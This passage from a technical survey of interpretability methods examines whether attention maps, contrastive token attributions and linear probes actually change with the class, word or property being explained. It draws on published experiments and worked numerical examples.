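Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, uses only the attention weights. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others, and the attention matrix A records what share comes from each one. The shares in a row add up to 1. Rollout multiplies these matrices across layers to estimate how much of each patch has reached the classification token. In Nishankar and colleagues' notation, the result after layer L is

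R_L = ½ (A_L + I) · R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I.

The identity matrix I represents the connection that carries each token's own signal past the attention step. Suppose the classification token in the first layer takes 0.2 from itself, 0.6 from one patch and 0.2 from another. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the last layer, the row for the classification token becomes the map.

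The formula for the attention map does not include the class. The network computes its attention weights before its class scores, so replacing the final classifier with one for different classes would leave the map unchanged. A query-swap test on classes would therefore give a correlation of exactly 1 for every picture, so there is no need to run it.

Rollout lets the user choose a token by reading a different row of the matrix, but the choice matters less with depth, as it does in the products of non-negative matrices behind relevance propagation. If two tokens have rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) in A in every layer, averaging with the identity gives (0.85, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.8), so each layer multiplies the difference between the tokens' rows by 0.65. After 12 layers, the depth of ViT-B/16, less than 0.6 per cent of the difference remains. Attention in a real model varies by layer, so the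 actual rate could be quite different.

Standard evaluations can easily fail to reveal that a method has no class term. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, explained only the class that each network predicted. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods, with a score of 0.09 against 1.94 for Grad-CAM. Its maps were stable partly because they were nearly flat, and their brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64 per cent of pictures, compared with 61 per cent for a random pixel.

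*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared methods on photographs of Mexican buildings in four architectural classes. Rollout beat Grad-CAM on all five of the paper's measures of how the prediction changes when parts of the picture are hidden or revealed, although rollout's maps can't depend on the class.

Kibria and Lafond (2026) defend one use of rollout in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. Each of their photographs shows a single labeled bird, so they consider a map that isn't specific to a class still informative about where the model focuses. This is reasonable for comparing two ways of training a model, as they did, but the same map couldn't be used to explain why the model chose one species over another.

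### Weighting attention by the gradient

Chefer and colleagues proposed in 2021 to bring the class back with gradients. Ayyar and colleagues use a simple form of the idea. For each layer they replace A with

A ⊙ ∇A(c) + I,

where ∇A(c) is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. An attention weight now counts for more if raising it would raise the score of class c. Chefer and colleagues' own method multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the raw attention weight, and drops negative products.

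As in GradSkip, the class affects every layer, so we can't use the theorem about matrix products to determine whether the maps change with the class. The maps for two classes will still have much in common, because they use the same attention weights and identity matrix. A patch that receives almost no attention will usually stay dark whatever the class.

Ayyar and colleagues also tested a filtered version of rollout with and without the gradient. On the buildings, adding the gradient improved all five scores. The gradient might have made the map specific to the class, or it might have only removed attention that had no effect on any class. Comparing the maps for two classes on the same picture would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the five scores is based on that comparison.

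### Patches that draw attention whatever the question

Vision-language models take a picture and a text prompt and write an answer. The user's question takes the place of the class, and the usual map shows the attention weights from the question or answer tokens to each image patch. Unlike rollout on an image classifier, this map can depend on the question, but whether it does varies by layer.

In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) gave a model the same picture of a café with three prompts. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board when they asked for the price of an espresso, moved to the clock when they asked for the time, and spread more widely when they asked for a description. In the early and final layers, it fell on nearly the same few patches for all three prompts. They report the same pattern when measuring, layer by layer, how much the most-attended 5 per cent of patches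 overlapped across prompts. Averaging over all layers would combine attention that changes with the question and attention that doesn't.

*See What You Are Told* (2025) had already named such patches visual attention sinks. They receive high attention from unrelated words, such as "banana", and stay in the same places whichever word is examined.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) investigates what turns an image patch into a sink. A patch counted as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. In seven of ten models, sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. The language model seems to matter more than the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have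 the same encoder but different language models, and sinks held 2 per cent of the attention in the first and 24 per cent in the second.

The sink patches attract attention because of their keys. A key is a vector the model computes for each token, and a token receives more attention when its key matches another token's query vector. Language models usually have a text token that attracts attention regardless of its content, and the sink patches' keys pointed in almost the same direction as that token's key. When Zhang and colleagues removed this direction from the sinks' keys in four models, the sinks' share of attention fell to zero, while removing a random direction changed nothing. When they gave the text token's key to eight random patches, those patches received 91 to 97 per cent of the image attention.

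This also explains why the sinks don't move. In these prompts the picture comes before the question, and each token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the question can't affect the patches' keys.

Zhang and colleagues then edited the sinks' keys in every layer and compared the model before and after. The table shows the four models with strong sinks and ordinary attention.

| Model | Most-attended patch on the object, before | After | Same answer as before |
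|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 97% |

The attention on the object hardly changed. Most of the attention that had been on the sinks went back to the text token, and the object stood out only because the brighter patches were gone. So the original map contained information about the question, but anyone who looked only at its brightest point would have missed it.

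The edit isn't safe for every model. In the three Gemma-4 models, most layers can attend to only a limited stretch of the prompt, which doesn't include the text token. In those layers, image patches take over the text token's role, and the model uses their content. The edit barely moved the map's peak in these models, but it considerably changed the output of the 12-billion-parameter version.

### Dividing by the map for a generic prompt

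A simpler remedy needs no access to the keys. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) runs the model twice on the same picture, once with the question and once with "Write a general description of the image," and divides the first attention map by the second, patch by patch. A sink that draws the same attention both times gets a value of 1, and a patch that draws more attention with the question gets a higher value. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) uses the same division and always takes the result from the 24th layer.

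Two other papers changed the formula. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which is about aerial and satellite pictures, adds a small constant to the denominator. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) subtracts the generic map instead of dividing by it. An invented example with a constant of 0.01 shows how much this can matter.

| Patch | Attention, question | Attention, generic prompt | Divided | Divided, with constant | Subtracted |
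|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Clock | 0.040 | 0.010 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.030 |
| Blank wall | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 0.0018 |

Plain division ranks the blank wall first because its small amount of attention was even smaller under the generic prompt. Adding the constant or using subtraction fixes this. But subtraction can overrate regions that receive a lot of attention under both prompts. If the sink's share rose slightly to 0.64 for the question, its difference of 0.04 would exceed the clock's, even though its ratio would be only 1.07.

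All these versions are contrastive: they show where the model attends more for a specific question than for a generic prompt to describe the image. If the question is about the main object, the generic prompt would draw attention there too, and the correction could remove the region that mattered.

Dividing also makes a query-swap test harder to interpret. Using the same generic map to divide the maps for two questions removes their shared peaks, so the correlation between them may fall sharply, even though the ratio between their values at each patch doesn't change. A lower correlation therefore shows that the difference has become easier to see, not that the model's attention depends more on the question.

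Even a map that changes with the question may not explain the answer. When Zhang and colleagues redirected attention from the sinks to the image, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. Song and Yoo report better answers after steering attention towards chosen regions. Two of their three ways of choosing regions don't use the question, so any improvement from those two can't come from matching the region to it.

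## Do explanations of a language model change with the word being explained?

For a text-only language model, the possible queries are the tens of thousands of words it could produce next. A token attribution scores each token in the prompt by how much it contributed to one of those words. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and asked why it predicted "barking". A standard method gave the highest score to "from", and they found that the token just before the prediction usually scores highest.

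"From" matters because it rules out verbs without "-ing". But it supports "crying" and "walking" as much as "barking", so its high score can't explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of the other two.

### Three scores and a choice of target

Let q(w) be the model's output for word w, and xᵢ the embedding of prompt token i, which is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Yin and Neubig started from three common scores:

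- Gradient norm: take the gradient of q(w) with respect to xᵢ and add up the absolute values of its entries.
- Gradient × input: take the dot product of that gradient and xᵢ.
- Erasure: replace xᵢ with zeros and measure how far q(w) falls.

Like absolute-value maps for images, the gradient norm doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the word being explained. Erasure works like occlusion and needs an extra run of the model for each token.

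The user also has to choose q. Logits and probabilities are both common choices, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the logit for its gradient methods and the probability for erasure. Any disagreement between the gradient and erasure scores may therefore come from the choice of q instead of the method.

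Models split many words into several tokens, and that paper explains only the first, so two words that begin with the same token get exactly the same scores. In Llama-2 and Phi-2, the first token was sometimes an empty string, so the researchers used the second token instead. Otherwise, they would have explained the same empty token for many different words.

For a whole answer, the usual target is the log-probability of the sequence, which is the sum of each token's log-probability given the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

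### What two words have in common

A language model computes all its logits from one final vector h. Each word w has an output vector u(w), and its logit is the dot product h · u(w). If ū is the average output vector over the vocabulary, then

logit(w) = h · ū + h · (u(w) − ū).

The first term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax. An attribution for the raw logit still includes that term, and when it is large, the attributions for any two words will look alike.

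Suppose a prompt of three tokens gets the scores (0.2, 0.5, 3.1) for word A and (0.6, 0.1, 3.0) for word B. The two sets of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and a heat map for either word would highlight only the third token. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives (−0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The first token raises B relative to A, the second raises A relative to B, and the third hardly affects the choice between them.

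The common part is easy to remove. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) subtracts ū from every output vector during training, which makes the average logit zero. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, does the same subtraction by default when it loads a model. An attribution method could therefore seem more sensitive to the word being explained when run in TransformerLens than in other software.

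Centring removes only what all words share. "From" raises the logits of "-ing" verbs above those of most other words, so much of its score should survive. A log-probability target removes more. Its gradient is

∇ log p(w) = ∇ logit(w) − Σᵥ p(v) · ∇ logit(v) = Σᵥ p(v) · [∇ logit(w) − ∇ logit(v)].

*DataDignity* (2026) gives the first form for the model's final vector. The second form shows that the log-probability already compares w with every other word, weighting likely words more heavily. If nearly all the likely words end in "-ing", most of the credit for "-ing" cancels out.

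The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p(w), so both rank the input tokens in the same order. If only two words have non-negligible probability, their gradients point in opposite directions, so the gradient norm ranks the input tokens the same way for both words, as absolute values did for the cat and the dog.

### One word rather than another

Yin and Neubig's contrastive versions replace q(w) with q(w) − q(f), where f is a foil. This resembles the subtraction that makes relevance maps for images specific to a class. For gradient × input and erasure, this is the same as subtracting the foil's scores from the word's scores. The gradient norm requires subtracting the gradients before taking absolute values. Among the reasons for "barking", "dog" stood out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when the foil was "walking".

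To test whether such answers are right, the researchers used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is why the last word is "themselves" rather than "herself". They ranked the prompt tokens by score and computed the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first token that counts as evidence. The table shows results for gradient × input on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model.

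| What the grammar depends on | Distance to evidence | Random scores, GPT-2 | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This" or "these" before a noun | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| The same, with an adjective between | 2.05 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| The gender of a pronoun | 2.94 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
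| The subject of a verb, with a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

On GPT-2, the plain method is almost perfect when the evidence is the last token and worse than random in the other rows, as we would expect if it picked the last token whatever the word being explained. On GPT-Neo, it picks the last token less often than random scoring would, so gradient × input doesn't favor the last token on every model.

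Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations align better with the evidence overall, especially when the evidence is far from the prediction. The size of the gain depends on the method. Averaged over the 11 sets of sentences with published scores, contrast raises the alignment of gradient × input from 0.60 to 0.66 on GPT-2, but only from 0.56 to 0.57 on GPT-Neo, where random scores also reach 0.57. Erasure improves from 0.60 to 0.65 on GPT-2 and from 0.61 to 0.73 on GPT-Neo.

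The test also favours the contrastive methods by design, because the evidence is defined as the reason for choosing one form over the other. The plain methods are meant to explain more broadly why a word has a high logit, so a plain explanation that misses "teenagers" may still correctly explain the high logit of "themselves".

Their user study tested whether the explanations help people predict what the model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt, two possible next words and an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had favoured. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, for a total of 4,000 guesses. The model was right in half of the examples.

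| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast improved people's accuracy by about 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. The benefit is small, and people still did little better than chance when the language model was wrong. It is also unclear which cases the benefit comes from. The averages in the table suggest cases where the language model was wrong, but in Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between students and word pairs, the gain is significant only where the language model was right. Contrast had its clearest effect on how useful people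 found erasure, rather than on their accuracy.

A third experiment comes closer to a query-swap test. It used common words as targets and 10,000 other words as foils, then grouped the foils by how similar their explanations were. When the target was "he", female pronouns such as "she" and "herself" formed a group. When it was "black", colours formed one group and nationalities another. Contrastive explanations on GPT-2 therefore change with the foil, and in ways that make linguistic sense.

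### Splitting the logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) builds its scores from the model's structure instead of gradients. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token position. The logit is a dot product with the final vector, so it splits exactly into contributions from each layer. Each attention layer's contribution splits further by the positions it read from.

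By the middle of the network, however, the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit estimates these mixtures and uses them to divide each position's contribution to the logit among the input tokens. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contributions to the logit change with the word being explained, while the mixture estimates stay the same. Subtracting the foil's scores gives the contrastive version.

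They tested contrastive scores on six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using nine of the BLiMP sets and two other collections. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the mixing step aligned with the evidence better than the gradient and erasure methods. ALTI-Logit was the best method when the evidence was far from the predicted word. In one example, a choice between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit identified the subject, "report", while the three older methods missed it and disagreed with one another.

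The words that should determine the correct grammatical form also contributed less to the logit difference when the model chose the wrong form. This is useful evidence because it connects the scores to the model's choices. But all the comparisons use a foil, so they don't show whether plain ALTI-Logit scores change much from word to word. The test sentences are short and tidy. The researchers recommend using the method alongside others as a debugging tool.

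### Attention to the first token

A token's position can also make explanations alike. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98 per cent of attention heads, the parallel attention units within each layer. This token is often just a marker for the start of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its attention somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural place because every later token can attend to it, while it can't attend to any of them.

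Researchers disagree about what the first token does for the model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that it is an empty position for unneeded attention and another that it stores information for later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work supporting a more active role. However, a fixed start marker's vector doesn't depend on what follows, so it can't store anything about a particular prompt, and only the amount of attention it gets can vary. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the marker can still badly degrade a model that learned to rely on it. A high score for the first token can therefore be accurate but provide no information about the word being explained.

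Raw attention, like attention rollout, has no term for the word being explained, so its weights are the same for every candidate word.

Relevance propagation scores depend on the word being explained, but the first token can dominate them too. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left out the first token and other special tokens when scaling their scores, because these tokens often receive disproportionately large relevance. Including the first token can change the result of a query-swap test. In an invented example, the scores (50, 3, −1) and (50, −1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which falls to −0.6 when the first token is left out.

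Leaving out the first token can also hide part of the answer. In one mathematical problem, Tan and colleagues found that most of the model's preference for a wrong token over the right one came from the first token, and little came from the reasoning in the prompt. The subtraction didn't remove the first token's contribution here because that token favoured one candidate over the other. This suggests the model had a standing preference for the wrong token.

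These effects may be weaker in some newer models. Some designs add a gate that lets an attention head output nothing, which removes the need to put spare attention on the first token.

### Swapping the target in recent models

Tests that keep the prompt fixed and change only the target word are rare for recent models. The closest is a small check by Tan and colleagues, who used AttnLRP to study mistakes by small Qwen3 models. In one case, the prompt forbade commas and the model wrote one anyway. They explained why the model preferred the comma to the word "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

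For each of 12 mistakes, they repeated the analysis with three other foils. On average, 7.5 of the 10 tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. Two random sets of 10 tokens would share about two in a 54-token prompt, the average length for one of their benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that their conclusions are stable. They may be right, since comparing a forbidden comma with any good alternative should point to the same instruction. But every comparison includes the mistaken token's logit, which could also produce the overlap if it outweighs the foils' logits. Repeating the test with an implausible foil would help distinguish between these two causes.

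In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared the scores for two longer targets. They asked Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, then asked them to explain their answers. They scored each prompt's words once for the answer and once for the explanation, with sequence log-probability as the target. They computed the scores with LIME, which hides random words and fits a simple linear formula to the results, and with a version of integrated gradients.

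| 8-billion-parameter model, one set of questions | Spearman correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.02 |

These values are far below the 0.98 in the example with words A and B, so token attributions don't always look alike. This may be partly because log-probabilities leave out the common part of the logits, and because Admoni and colleagues excluded punctuation and formatting tokens. Noise from LIME's 500 random maskings per target could also lower the similarity.

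Admoni and colleagues treat high similarity as good because it suggests that a model's explanation relies on the same words as its answer, and they trained models to increase it. But an attribution method that ignored the target would give every explanation perfect similarity, even a false one. Their measure therefore needs a control, such as the similarity between the attribution scores for an answer and for an unrelated text after the same prompt. They also found that the gains from training didn't carry over from one attribution method to the other, which suggests that the gains partly reflect the method.

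### Long answers and reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may want to know which parts of the reasoning led to the conclusion. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, a method for this task and for tracing answers to documents. AT2 scores each part of the text by adding up the attention it receives, with each attention head weighted by its own coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers deleted random parts of the text and measured how the probability of the answer changed. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every example, while a simple average over heads was often inaccurate.

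AT2's formula limits how much its scores can change with the answer. The coefficients are the same for every answer, and the attention weights at the step that generates a token can't depend on which token the model picks. If the possible answers are the single tokens "yes" and "no", AT2 must give both identical scores. Longer answers can receive different scores because the attention weights at later steps depend on the answer's earlier tokens. Deletion tests on the answer the model actually gave can't reveal this limit.

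*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that does depend on the chosen text. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with selected tokens masked, then measures the change in the log-probability of a fixed response or any chosen part of it. It divides this change among the tokens, with positive scores for tokens that support the chosen text and negative scores for tokens that oppose it.

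A full response may contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning and only a few that state the answer, so two responses with the same reasoning but different answers could have similar scores. An explanation of the whole response would then contain little information about the answer. Explaining only the answer avoids this problem.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace recovered more of the known evidence than an earlier method when the task was to find facts hidden in long texts. It also had the best results on most deletion tests. Neither kind of test swaps the target. Some of the tasks ask for several facts from one text, so researchers could easily explain each fact separately and check whether the highest scores move to the sentence that contains it.

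### Choosing the foil

A contrastive explanation depends on the foil, which the user chooses. Suppose the vocabulary contains only words A and B from the earlier example and a word C with scores (0.1, 0.9, 2.0). If each word's scores add up to its logit, different targets give the following explanations for A.

| Target | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
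| A rather than B | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A rather than C | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Centred logit of A | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Log-probability of A, by gradient × input | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The second token is the main reason the model predicts A rather than B, but it counts against A when the foil is C. Both answers are correct, but someone who wants to show that a certain token mattered could try foils until one gives that result.

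One safeguard is to fix the rule for choosing the foil before computing any scores. Tan and colleagues first looked for the highest-ranked alternative that would put the model back on a correct path. This leaves less room for choice, but they found no suitable foil for 67 per cent of the failures on an instruction-following test and 68 per cent on a test of longer tasks. Their conclusions therefore apply mainly to mistakes that changing a single token could have fixed.

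A log-probability target avoids the need to choose one alternative by averaging over all of them in proportion to their probability. But opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In the table, the second token scores only 0.08, although it strongly favours A over B and just as strongly favours C over A.

The alternatives can also come from the model itself. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 questions. They grouped the answers by meaning and by scores for the model's internal features, computed from centred logits. Some answers with similar meanings had quite different scores, and some with different meanings had similar ones. Explaining a single answer would miss this variety, and explaining one answer against a single foil might miss it too.

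For a single prediction, a practical approach is to report explanations for several foils from different groups, including one where the user already knows how the explanation should change. After "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" should matter little to the choice of "barking" over "crying", but a great deal to the choice of "barking" over "bark". If "from" gets the same score in both cases, the method is probably not responding to the foil.

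## Does a probe find what it was asked for?

Every word or class has its own logit, so an attribution always has something in the model to explain. A researcher defines the property a probe is trained to detect by labelling examples, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Probes can be query-invariant in two ways. A probe may succeed whatever the labels are, so its accuracy is poor evidence about the property. Probes for different properties may also have nearly the same direction, so that a "truth" probe gives the same readings as an "obedience" probe.

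### Training and reading a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves one layer's activation vector h for each text or word. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

p(h) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. A simpler kind of linear probe sets w to the average activation of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it. Larger probes add hidden layers of neurons between h and the answer.

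High accuracy on new examples suggests that the activations contain information about the property. The vector w is the probe's direction in activation space. For lie detectors, the usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards scores 0.

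### Random labels for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether probes for parts of speech depend on grammar. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and 45 tags such as "singular noun". For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

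| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe in the table scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on real tags and more than 21 points higher on random tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scores slightly higher on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3). That probe's accuracy alone therefore can't show that ELMo represents grammar.

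Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which may explain its slightly higher accuracy.

### Should selectivity decide which probe to use?

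Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against choosing a weaker probe because it is more selective. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the tag. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so choosing a weaker one only makes the estimate worse.

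They also object to the control task. It gives each word a single tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb in real text, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Under Pimentel and colleagues' definition, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. This is because a model almost never gives two sentences exactly the same activations, so a perfect probe could work out the original sentence. Such a probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this odd consequence and conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, which is close to what control tasks were meant to measure.

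Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

loss = uncertainty about the tags − mutual information + the probe's own error.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a probe that fits well. This is a sound reason to use a control, but their further claim that randomising the labels is equivalent to randomising the activations has weaker support. Their derivation treats random labels as independent of the activations, yet Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71 per cent of such labels from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially in a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the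 representation as well as the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz also report that the two controls "highly agree" on which probes are good, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort, the number of bits one person needs to send the tags to another who has only the activations. A tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so guessing among 45 tags takes about 5.5 bits per tag. The sender transmits a small first portion at that rate, both people train the same probe on it, and they use that probe to encode the next portion. If the tags follow a simple rule, the remaining ones soon take few bits, whereas random tags keep taking many bits until each word has appeared.

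| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. But the random tags took far more bits to send in all ten settings. Description length is therefore the better measure for a query-swap test on labels, and it doesn't require choosing a weak probe.

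Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). A looser version shuffles the labels of individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes 13 models for the state of the evidence they have to answer from. Shuffling reduced accuracy on a three-way task from between 0.69 and 0.91 to about 0.33. But no probe of any size can predict randomly assigned labels better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, so this control can expose a mistake in the test procedure, but not a probe that memorises words or follows a related property.

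### Probing an untrained network

Another control keeps the labels but uses an untrained network, as in the model-randomization test. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output tagged parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 96.6 for ELMo's trained second layer. When Voita and Titov randomised everything above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but sending the tags took 294 kilobits instead of 192.

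Both tests kept the trained word vectors, which already hold much of the information about parts of speech. But even a fully random network can preserve information about its input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in raw activations without training a probe, reports detection scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained networks and 0.76 to 0.84 for trained ones. It attributes the untrained networks' above-chance scores to similar inputs staying similar after random transformations.

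*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a probe on a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The paper recommends treating random networks as the null hypothesis, so that a finding about a trained network counts only if it clearly differs from the results for random networks. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

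Comparing a probe's results with those from an untrained network shows whether training made a difference, but not which property the probe found. A "truth" probe could easily beat this control by detecting how likely a sentence is, since a trained language model represents that too.

### Two labels, one direction

Suppose activations have two dimensions. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the answer complies with the user's instructions and −2 if it doesn't. Truth and compliance usually go together, so a training set of 100 answers might look like this:

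| Answer | Number | Activation | Truth probe's score | Compliance probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, complies | 45 | (1, 2) | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| True, doesn't comply | 5 | (1, −2) | −4.4 | −6.4 |
| False, complies | 5 | (−1, 2) | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| False, doesn't comply | 45 | (−1, −2) | −8.4 | −9.6 |

The average activation is (1, 1.6) for true answers and (−1, −1.6) for false ones, so the difference-of-averages probe for truth is (2, 3.2). The same calculation for compliance gives (1.6, 4). The cosine similarity between the two probes is 0.98, and they classify every answer the same way. The truth probe is right about truth for 90 per cent of answers and about compliance for all of them, so it is wrong about truth whenever the two conflict.

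With 25 answers of each kind, the probes would be (2, 0) and (0, 4), which are perpendicular. Logistic regression could also find the right direction from the original 100 answers, because the ten exceptions show that only the first dimension always matches truth. Without the exceptions, the two sets of labels would be identical, and no training method could determine which property the researcher meant.

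### Looking for truth without labels

Labels for truth are hard to get when a model knows things that people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels to fit the probe. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". After removing the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, it trains a probe to minimise

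[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probability of 0.5 for every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 4 per cent more accurate on average than asking the model directly, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the model to answer incorrectly.

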